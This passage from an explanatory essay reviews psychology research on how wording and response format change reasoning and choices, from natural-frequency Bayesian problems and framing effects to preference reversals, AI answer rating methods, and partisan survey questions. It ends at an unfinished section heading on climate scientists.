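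Most of the managers' wrong answers were too low, while the physicians had greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. So simply lowering all answers to such problems would not correct them, even though the problems have the same mathematical structure.

### Why most people still get the answer wrong

One reason is that many people don't use the counts they are given. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the written calculations of 180 German university students, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in probabilities and one in counts. When they had counts, they turned them back into probabilities 49 percent of the time. Few of those who did this got the right answer:

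| Problem stated in | Student calculated with | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

The students chose their own method, so these differences could mean that better mathematicians prefer counts. But the group with the strongest mathematical training was no more likely to calculate with counts, although it got 50 percent of the answers right compared with 21 percent for the rest. Weber and colleagues suspect that students fall back on probabilities because they practised them at school. They compare this to a classic experiment in which people learned a complicated way to measure water with three jars and kept using it when a much simpler way would have worked.

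Unclear wording can also cancel out the benefit of counts. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. Participants did better with counts than with probabilities only when the researchers had also improved the wording. A standard version of a problem about screening for Down syndrome referred to "12 of every 15 such women", leaving readers to work out which women it meant. The improved version named the group in full and introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", a hint that the two numbers need adding. Earlier studies had often changed the wording along with the numbers, so clearer writing may explain some of the differences they attributed to counts.

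People also need some skill with numbers to benefit from counts. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave about 340 college students two problems and an 11-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand basic numbers and probabilities. When the problems used counts, the more numerate half of the students solved the medical problem 27 percent of the time and the one about car accidents 31 percent of the time. The less numerate half solved them only 7 and 10 percent of the time. Hardly anyone in either half solved the problems when they used probabilities.

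A typical mistake was to find the right number of cases but compare it with the wrong total. In the problem about car accidents, 55 out of 555 trips with a drunk driver ended in an accident, but many students answered 55 out of 10,000, the total number of trips. These students hadn't understood which group the question was about.

Counts may also change how large a risk feels. Chapman and Liu note that in an earlier experiment by Peters and colleagues, less numerate people rated a risk of 10 out of 100 as higher than a risk of 10 percent. Switching to counts could therefore change people's answers to a question such as "Is this risk acceptable?" without improving their understanding.

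### Are people suited to counts, or to clear groups?

There are two main explanations for why counts help. One, which psychologists call the ecological account, comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who first documented the effect. They proposed that human minds are suited to counts because people have always learned about risks by seeing events happen one after another, whereas percentages are a recent invention. They compared someone struggling with probabilities to a calculator that works with Arabic numerals but can't read Roman ones.

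According to the rival nested-sets account, counts help because they show which groups are part of which. In the mammography problem, 8 of the 10 women with cancer test positive, and those 10 are among the 1,000 women screened. If this account is right, any wording or diagram that makes these relations equally clear should help just as much, even without counts.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe a training experiment in which students learned to solve such problems with diagrams and either counts or statements about chances. Both groups did well after the training, getting between 64 and 74 percent right. The results were about five times as probable if the two methods worked equally well as if they didn't, which favours the nested-sets account. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*,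 Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer found that differences in how people think predict their success on these problems, which is easier to explain if working out the groups takes deliberate thought.

Supporters of the ecological account reply that numerate people may be better at turning a problem into counts in their heads. Brase and Hill reviewed the evidence and judged the ecological approach clearly better (*Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, 2015). Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have argued that their original paper already included the relations between groups and the simpler calculation. The accounts overlap so much that it is hard to design an experiment that would settle the dispute.

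Both accounts support using counts for problems like the mammography one. They differ more on one-off events, such as whether a particular dam will fail this year, where counts can sound artificial. If the nested-sets account is right, a clear description of the chances might work as well as counts for these events.

### Shortcuts and expertise

Wrong answers to these problems are often far from random. Fenwick and colleagues describe an analysis by Woike and colleagues of more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in probabilities. Six rules, of which only Bayes' rule is correct, accounted for about 64 percent of the answers. Applied to the mammography problem, they would give:

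| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Subtract the false-alarm rate from 100% | 90.4% |
| Give the detection rate | 80% |
| Subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate | 70.4% |
| Use Bayes' rule | 7.8% |
| Give the share of women who have cancer | 1% |
| Multiply that share by the detection rate | 0.8% |

The first three rules all produce high answers, so people using any of them would broadly agree with one another and be badly wrong.

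Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on which format works best, and should study how some people learn to solve these problems in any format. They claim that people with mathematical training can be highly accurate with probabilities, but their main evidence is their own unpublished study. Other studies offer some support. For example, medical students in South Korea got about 86 percent right after training with either counts or a formula, and those who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it as with counts.

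The effects of training with counts seem to last longer, however. In another study they describe, people who had learned to use counts were still highly accurate five weeks later, while the accuracy of those who had learned Bayes' rule fell from about 60 percent to about 20 percent. When the researchers offered a reward for good performance, the Bayes' rule group stayed at around 70 percent, partly because some of them went back and practised.

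Stating a problem in counts works better than teaching people to convert probabilities into counts themselves. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 medical students two pages of instructions and then tested them on two harder problems. Of the students who had learned to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, 18 percent solved one problem and 22 percent solved the other. Of those who had learned to turn probabilities into counts, 40 percent solved each problem. Of those whose instructions and problems were both in counts, 73 and 81 percent solved the two problems, respectively.

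### Questions about two things at once

Counts don't help with every question about the same numbers. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked 335 students for joint probabilities, the chance that two things are both true, in *How general is the natural frequency effect?* An example from the mammography problem would be the chance that a woman has cancer *and* gets a positive result. Counts gave no general advantage. They helped when students saw the information in a double tree, a diagram that splits the women first by one feature and then by the other. But students did better with probabilities when they read an ordinary description or a two-by-two table.

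The number of steps probably explains much of this. A table of probabilities shows the joint probability in one cell, which people only need to find. With a table of counts, they have to find the number of women who have cancer and a positive result, as well as the total number of women. In an earlier study cited by Stegmüller and colleagues, 78 percent answered a question of this kind correctly from a table of probabilities, and 52 percent from a table of counts. The number of steps doesn't easily explain the better results with ordinary text, where the students had to multiply the probabilities themselves.

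The best-known question about joint probabilities concerns a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman put the question to 142 students in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

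Some people may have misunderstood the question, because "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to imply that she is not a feminist when the other option is a feminist bank teller. If so, adding that she may or may not be active in the feminist movement would make the question clearer. But people make the same mistake when there is little room for misunderstanding. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does. The longer sequence looks more typical of a die that is mostly green.

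Asking about frequencies sometimes reduces the mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people estimated what share of the men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what share had had one and were over 55. When asked for percentages, 65 percent gave a higher number for the second group. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did.

But the evidence is mixed. Stegmüller and colleagues report that people did better in one experiment when they imagined 200 people who fitted Linda's description, but that another experiment, which compared several problems including the die, found no consistent difference. Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed, tried to settle the matter by designing experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter. They reported in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (2001) that frequencies did not reliably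 remove the mistake. Frequency wording is therefore worth trying on questions of this kind, but it doesn't always help.

### The same logic with different subjects

People can also do better or worse on a logical problem depending on what it is about. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they would have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

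The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. But the 4 can't break the rule, since consonants can have even numbers too. Johnson-Laird and Wason combined the results for 128 people in *A theoretical analysis of insight into a reasoning task* (1970), and only 5, or 4 percent, had chosen the right pair.

Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task*, asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards showed either a person's drink or their age. Of 40 students, 29 correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved an abstract version. But an everyday subject was not enough by itself, since a rule about which form of transport someone took to which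 city did not help the Florida students, although it had helped British students in an earlier experiment.

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that people have a special ability to detect cheats. Her participants did well even with unfamiliar social rules, such as one that allowed only men with a tattoo to eat a certain food. When she reversed the rule so that the cards that would expose a cheat were no longer the logically correct ones, most people still chose them. This suggests that they were answering a substitute question, "Who might be cheating?", which has the same answer as the logical question in the usual version.

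Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, disputed the need for a special ability. They also got good results with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making it natural to think about cases that would break the rule. The abstract and drinking versions also ask different questions. People solving the abstract version have to find out whether a rule is true, while those solving the drinking version know the rule and have to find out who is breaking it. The second question may be easier, so the jump from 0 to 29 correct answers out of 40 is much weaker evidence that rewording helps than the experiments with counts are.

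### When people already believe the conclusion

A familiar subject can also make people reason worse. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument went roughly like this: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could still be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

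Across their three experiments, people accepted conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

People accepted believable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises more often than unbelievable conclusions that did, a tendency known as belief bias. Given equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, people were right about 59 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 73 percent when it was not. One explanation is that people examine an argument more carefully when they don't believe its conclusion.

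Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disagreed, arguing in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs* that believing a conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid, but no better or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Klauer and Kellen challenged their analysis the following year. If Dube, Rotello and Heit are right, replacing the cigarettes with neutral terms would make people less likely to call the argument valid, but no better at judging whether it is.

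Neutral terms can also make problems harder. People solved the selection task much more often when it was about underage drinking than when it was about letters and numbers. So neither "make the question concrete" nor "make it abstract" is good general advice. Whether a concrete subject helps depends on whether it draws attention to the cases that matter or to what people already believe.

### From puzzles to contested questions

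Experiments on belief bias may not show how people judge contested questions, such as which party's policies reduce crime. Participants are supposed to take the premises for granted, and in real life it is often sensible not to. If an argument concludes that vitamin tablets have no nutritional value, a reader may have good reason to suspect that one of its premises is false, even if the logic is valid. In an experiment on logic, rejecting the conclusion for that reason would count as bias.

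Participants solving the mammography problem have no reason to doubt the false-alarm rate, and few have any stake in whether the answer is 8 percent or 80. In a public argument about whether to screen women at 40, by contrast, people may distrust the figures or the organisation that published them. Even if they agree that 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, they may disagree about screening because some care more about the 8 cancers it finds and others about the 95 women it alarms needlessly. Counts make both numbers easier to understand, but people can still disagree about how much weight each deserves.

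## Experiments in which equivalent wordings change choices and values

When researchers reword a value question, such as whether screening women at 40 is worth the false alarms, they can't judge which wording worked better by checking responses against a correct answer. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on rewording such questions since the early 1980s, mostly by describing the same options differently or by asking people to answer in a different format.

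### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between Programme A, which would save 200 people, and Programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose Programme A.

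Another 155 students chose between programmes described in terms of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. C has the same outcome as A, and D has the same outcome as B, but only 22 percent chose C. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have contradicted themselves had they answered both versions. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians.

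They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before. One formula that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to people's choices is

value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

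The word "saved" makes people measure outcomes as gains from 600 deaths, while "die" makes them measure losses from no deaths. Ignoring the theory's adjustments to probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better. In the version about deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth about −439 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −418, so the gamble looks better.

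### How large the effect is

Later studies found the same pattern, though usually with a smaller gap. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reports that across more than 40 studies closely modelled on the disease problem, 63 percent of people chose the certain option when it was worded as a gain and 41 percent when it was worded as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original experiment.

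Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found a d of 0.31 for framing effects on risky choices in general. A 2018 update, which corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, estimated it at 0.52. Many Labs, a project in which laboratories repeated well-known experiments and reported every result, found 0.60, and a similar measure was 0.61 among more than 100,000 participants in 49 countries. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to raising a success rate from 36 to 64 percent.

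Wording also affects moral judgements. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.50 when different people read the positive and negative wordings. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

Some kinds of framing have much smaller effects. Messages that stress the benefits of doing something, such as going for a cancer test, differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10 from messages that stress the dangers of not doing it. In an experiment with real payments that Kühberger describes, the usual pattern appeared only when the sums were fairly large.

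Choosing different judges probably wouldn't prevent framing effects. People who had to deliberate showed a smaller effect in some experiments, but Kühberger found no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing. Skill with numbers also made little difference, whereas in the mammography problem numerate people gained much more from the better wording.

### When the descriptions are complete

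The wordings in the standard disease problem aren't equivalent for every reader. Option A, "200 people will be saved", leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. Option C, "400 people will die", can likewise mean at least 400. Someone who reads the sentences this way has a good reason to prefer A to C.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 variants and found that changing which outcomes the descriptions mentioned could enlarge, remove or reverse the risky-choice framing effect. Earlier researchers had mostly found that the effect disappeared when both options were described in full. DeKay and Dou still found an effect with full descriptions, but only 97 people had seen them.

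DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. They chose the gamble at these rates:

| What the descriptions mentioned | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 23.8% | 47.5% |
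| Good and bad outcomes of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the outcomes that strengthen the usual effect | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Only the outcomes that work against it | 62.0% | 20.7% |

In the gain wording, the third row paired "200 people will be saved" with "a two-in-three chance that no people will be saved", and the fourth paired "400 people will not be saved" with "a one-in-three chance that 600 people will be saved". Every row accurately described the same two options.

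Full descriptions cut the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 10. More than half of the standard effect may therefore come from omissions that clearer wording can fix. Almost all of the change was in the group given the loss wording, rather than both groups moving towards the middle. The remaining 10 points are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even when the rest of the sentence makes the numbers clear.

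### When the choice of words carries information

Readers can learn something about a writer from how they word even a complete description. For example, a friend who says a train is late on 3 days in 10, rather than on time on 7, may be trying to warn you. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that two wordings should count as equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They called this information equivalence.

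Their evidence suggests that speakers tend to mention whatever has increased compared with a reference point. People are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half full" can reasonably guess that someone has been filling it. Similarly, a doctor who says that 85 percent of patients survive a treatment may be hinting that this is better than usual. A patient who hears that 15 percent die may reasonably feel less hopeful, even though the survival rate is the same.

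The listener can rule out such hints only by knowing that the speaker had no reason to choose one wording over the other, for example because a coin toss decided it. Researchers rarely arrange this, so many of the rewordings that psychologists call equivalent are not equivalent by Sher and McKenzie's standard.

This explanation works well for percentages that people can't judge on their own, such as the survival rate of an unfamiliar treatment. It works less well when people have little left to infer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students could win real money, depending on which ball was drawn from a bag in front of them. Some students chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 42 percent of them chose the $30. Others had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance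 of $45. They had to choose before the first stage began, so their overall chances were the same as the first group's, but 74 percent chose the $30. Both groups knew the odds, so it is hard to see what they could have inferred from the wording.

Kühberger describes an experiment without words, in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds' choices followed much the same pattern as people's. This suggests that sensitivity to gains and losses doesn't depend on language, although changing what a bird expects is different from rewording a question.

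Frames can also influence what people think about. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (*Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, 2020) asked people to list their reasons while they chose. Those who read the gain version thought of arguments for the certain option earlier and more often, which statistically accounted for at least some of the difference in choices. This could happen either because people took the wording as a hint or because they followed whichever thought came first.

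### When people have no settled preference

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) offer another defence of people who change their answers. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, they point out that calling such changes irrational assumes that people have a complete ranking of the options. Often people don't, and it isn't clear that they should.

They give the example of someone who cares between two and three times as much about one feature of a product as about another. Suppose product X scores 5 on both features. It is clearly better than a product that scores 4 on the important feature and 6 on the other, because one point on the important feature is worth at least two on the other, and the rival gains only one. But a product that scores 4 and 7.5 can't be ranked against X, because the 2.5 points it gains on the other feature fall between two and three. Choosing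 X under one wording and this rival under another would not be a mistake, because the person's values don't determine which is better.

Many people may be in this position with the disease problem. They value human life but have never decided how much risk to accept to save more lives. Their choices are still a poor training signal, because an AI system trained on answers to the version about deaths would learn a preference for gambles that the people who gave those answers don't clearly have.

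Neither defence covers every case. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to make two choices together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73 percent took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the certain loss give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another group saw the combined bets, all 86 people chose the better one. Everyone prefers more money to less, so the combined wording clearly got better answers here.

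### Outrage and dollars

The format of an answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. To punish a company for bad conduct, American juries sometimes order it to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) investigated why these awards are so unpredictable. The researchers recruited 899 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, and gave each one short descriptions of injuries for which a company was to blame. In one, a child swallowed a large number of allergy pills because the bottle's childproof cap was defective.

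Some participants rated from 0 to 6 how outrageous the company's behaviour was. Others used the same scale to rate how severely the company should be punished, and a third group named a sum in dollars. People agreed fairly well about outrage and punishment, including across sexes and income levels, but their dollar awards varied widely. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later reported in *Noise* (2021) that disagreement between people accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the punishment ratings and 94 percent of the variation in the dollar awards.

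The participants seem to have agreed on which companies were worst, but had no shared idea of how many dollars a given amount of outrage was worth. For example, one juror might award $100,000, $500,000 and $1 million in three cases, while another awards $1 million, $5 million and $10 million. They rank the cases identically and agree that the last is ten times as bad as the first, but their awards differ tenfold in each case. When the researchers replaced each person's awards with that person's ranking of the cases, the share due to disagreement fell from 94 to 49 percent.

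Asking about outrage therefore produces much more agreement, but a court still has to decide how much the company must pay. People awarded more money against large companies than against small ones, although they didn't find the large companies' behaviour more outrageous. A fine that would ruin a small company might have little effect on a large one, so size is relevant to the award, and outrage ratings leave it out. A court could use the ratings only if someone else set the rate for converting them into dollars, and people might disagree about that too.

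### Choosing and pricing

Putting a price on something can even reverse people's preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) with pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

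When offered two bets, many people would rather play the safer one but ask a higher price for the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. This is probably because naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars on offer, so people start from the amount they could win, such as $16, and don't lower it enough.

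Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott suspected an artefact and tried to eliminate the reversals with real payments and other precautions, but reported in 1979 that they had failed. Tversky and Kahneman regarded pricing as convenient but severely biased. McKenzie and colleagues extend their defence to such cases, because someone with only a rough idea of what a bet is worth may have no single right price for it.

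People's answers can also depend on whether they see one option or two. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee (1996), people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the one that looked new and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the one that looked new and $27 for the torn one. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but most people need a comparison to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

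### Rating AI answers and comparing them

Developers who collect judgements of AI answers face a similar choice between scores and comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both kinds of judgement on answers from models of that time. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60 percent of the time, for both human annotators and an AI annotator. Some of these disagreements may be minor, since two answers can get the same score even if one is slightly better.

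The annotators also seemed to look for different things in each format. They gave higher scores to answers packed with information, but paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two answers. A comparison may have shown them a contradiction they would have missed in a single answer, much as seeing both dictionaries made the number of entries meaningful. Models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on scores when evaluators compared answers, but not when evaluators scored them.

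Comparing answers can be less reliable than scoring them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers distracting features that AI judges tend to like. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' comparisons but only about 9 percent of their score-based judgements. People might behave differently from AI judges, but the result is a reason not to assume that comparing answers always makes people more attentive to quality.

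Comparisons also leave out how much better one answer is than another. Correcting a dangerous medical error and improving a clumsy sentence each count as one win. Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that developers can't choose the best model overall from comparisons alone, because they need to know how much one improvement is worth relative to another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers. They are right that comparisons lack this information, but the punitive damages experiment suggests that the prices people name may be very noisy. If each person priced many answers, researchers could at least adjust for people who name high prices for everything.

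### Disagreements that may survive any rewording

People sometimes disagree because they care about different things. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) studied such differences in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. In their theory, moral judgement draws on five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants rated how relevant certain considerations were to deciding whether something was right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority.

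Liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to the other three concerns, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked people how much money they would want for doing various objectionable things, so the difference doesn't depend entirely on one response format.

If the theory is right, clearer wording can leave a disagreement untouched. Suppose two people agree that burning a flag at a protest injures nobody and insults the country. One thinks it is acceptable because nobody gets hurt, and the other thinks it is wrong because it is disloyal. Both understand the question. Rewording it as "Does burning the flag hurt anyone?" would make them agree, but only by leaving out the second person's objection.

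The main criticism is that the theory's separate concerns may all be concerns about harm. Schein and Gray argued in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as harming someone, and that liberals and conservatives mainly differ in where they see harm. Someone who objects to flag burning may think that it weakens a country and endangers its people. In that case, the two people in the example disagree about the facts after all, and asking them what they expect to happen could clarify the dispute, though people can also disagree about facts along party lines.

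Supporters of separate moral foundations often cite stories about taboo acts that supposedly harm nobody, such as a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, using contraception. Many people still condemn the act and struggle to say why. But in 2015, Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that many people didn't believe the act was harmless. Telling readers to assume that nobody gets hurt doesn't always make them assume it. This weakens the case for a separate concern with purity, but it doesn't show that everyone weighs the harms they see in the same way.

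### What would make one wording better

One possible test of a wording is whether answers stay similar when a researcher makes changes that ought not to matter. Complete descriptions of the disease problem do better on this test than the standard ones, since the gap between gain and loss wordings is less than half as large. But these experiments mostly compare groups, and an average can stay the same even if individuals change their answers in opposite directions. Answers are also more likely to be stable if they don't reflect something important, as outrage ratings don't reflect the size of the company.

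Agreement is an even less reliable way to choose between wordings. In the original disease problem, 72 percent of people chose the certain option under one wording and 78 percent chose the gamble under the other. Following the wording with more agreement would mean taking the gamble because of a six-percentage-point difference, which has no bearing on how many lives to risk.

The most demanding test is whether people would endorse their answer after seeing the other wordings and the arguments for each side. This comes closest to the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell had in mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a practical version, in which annotators say whether they prefer A or B given a particular argument. People who chose the two bets that added up to a $10 disadvantage would presumably abandon their first answers once they saw the total.

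It is much less clear how reflection would affect answers to the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought people want their preferences not to depend on wording but often can't tell which preference to give up. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering the two versions differently, and that hearing arguments for and against consistency hardly changes their minds. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people facing a hard choice ask "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" This may help someone choose a holiday, but an official choosing between disease programmes is deciding what will happen to other people.

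Irving and Askell expected some moral disagreements to persist even after ideal reflection. They proposed that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. A system could do the same when a preference reverses with the wording, but it would have to detect the reversal, which won't show up if annotators see only one version of each question.

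## Surveys on politically contested facts

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite two surveys as examples of a common pattern in which people report better conditions when their own party holds the presidency. In 1988, at the end of the Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency, interviewers asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980, when it was 7.1 percent. It had fallen to 5.5 percent, and more than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had got better, compared with about 30 percent of strong Democrats. In 1996, under the Democrat Bill Clinton, the budget deficit was shrinking fast, and 25 percent of Republicans said it was shrinking, compared with 39 percent of Democrats.

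Survey questions about politically contested facts have known answers, like the mammography problem, but they don't include the numbers needed to work them out, and the answers can make a party people care about look good or bad. Someone who gets one wrong may be guessing, may sincerely believe something false, or may know the right answer but give one that favors their side. Rewording could plausibly reduce guessing and partisan answers, but it is less clear what it could do about sincere false beliefs.

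### Which facts divide people

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, analysed a spring 2014 survey of 2,000 American adults in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*. Of those on the left, 75 percent said that human activity was the main cause of global warming, compared with 22 percent of those on the right. On the right, 58 percent saw no solid evidence that the earth had been warming at all. People's politics predicted how dangerous they thought global warming was about as well as calling themselves liberal or conservative predicted their party.

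Americans' views on evolution differ by religion. In the 2018 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, 49 percent said it was true that humans developed from earlier species of animals, and 38 percent said it was true that the universe began with a big explosion. The National Center for Science Education reports these figures in *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2020*.

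Few subjects are politically contested in this way. Kahan lists nuclear power, private gun ownership and fracking as other risks that split Americans by political outlook. But he found no such split over X-rays, mobile-phone radiation, raw milk or genetically modified food, although people understand these no better. For example, most people know as little about radiation from phones as about radiation from power stations. The theories about feedback and regular environments would predict poor judgement on both, but they don't explain why only radiation from power stations became a partisan issue.

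Kahan's explanation is that people learn most of what they know about science by watching those they trust, which works well until a position becomes a sign of belonging to one political side. Subjects can also become politically contested or stop being so. Kahan described the political fight over fluoride in drinking water as finished, but in 2025 Utah and Florida banned adding it.

### Asking what the theory says

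For many years, the US National Science Foundation tested the public's scientific knowledge with a short quiz. One true-or-false item read "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* states that half of the people in the 2012 General Social Survey got this version, and the other half got one that began "according to the theory of evolution". The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that the extra words raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 81 percent.

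Almost all the people who changed their answers were religious. Kahan compared people with the same score on an 18-item test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. With the original wording, someone with an average score had about an 80 percent chance of answering "true" if they were not very religious, but only about 30 percent if they were. With the new wording, the difference disappeared.

Lack of ability can't explain the original gap. The test included a version of the breast cancer problem, which hardly anyone with an average score could solve. A person scoring in the top 1 percent had a 79 percent chance of solving it, but only a 23 percent chance of calling the evolution statement true if they were religious.

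The new wording can be read as clarifying the original question or as replacing it with a different one. On the first reading, the foundation wanted to know what people had learned about science, religious respondents took the item as a question about their faith, and the extra words make clear which was meant. On the second, people can now answer correctly without believing the claim, just as anyone can agree that, according to astrology, people born in early August are Leos, without thinking that this tells us anything about them. The phrase "theory of evolution" also gives away much of the answer. Kahan acknowledges that the reworded item became extremely easy, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how much somebody knows.

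The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) describes a sensible way to choose between these readings. If a wording measures knowledge of science, people who get it right should also know more about other scientific facts. The board compared scores on nine other questions:

| Wording | How many more of the nine questions people answered correctly if they got this item right |
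|---|---|
| Humans developed from earlier animals | 1.1 |
| The same, "according to the theory of evolution" | 1.7 |
| The same question about elephants | 1.0 |
| The universe began with a big explosion | 1.3 |
| The same, "according to astronomers" | 1.7 |
| The universe is expanding | 1.0 |

Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving — but there’s a catch* reports that about three quarters of people answered the elephant question correctly, compared with half for the original question about humans. But the elephant version was no better at identifying people who knew more science. A rewording can therefore produce many more correct answers without measuring knowledge better.

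So the "according to" wording measures scientific knowledge better, but it doesn't measure how many people accept evolution. Neither wording shows whether people understand evolution. Kahan cites several studies in which people who said they believed in it were no better than others at explaining natural selection.

### Asking what climate scientists believe

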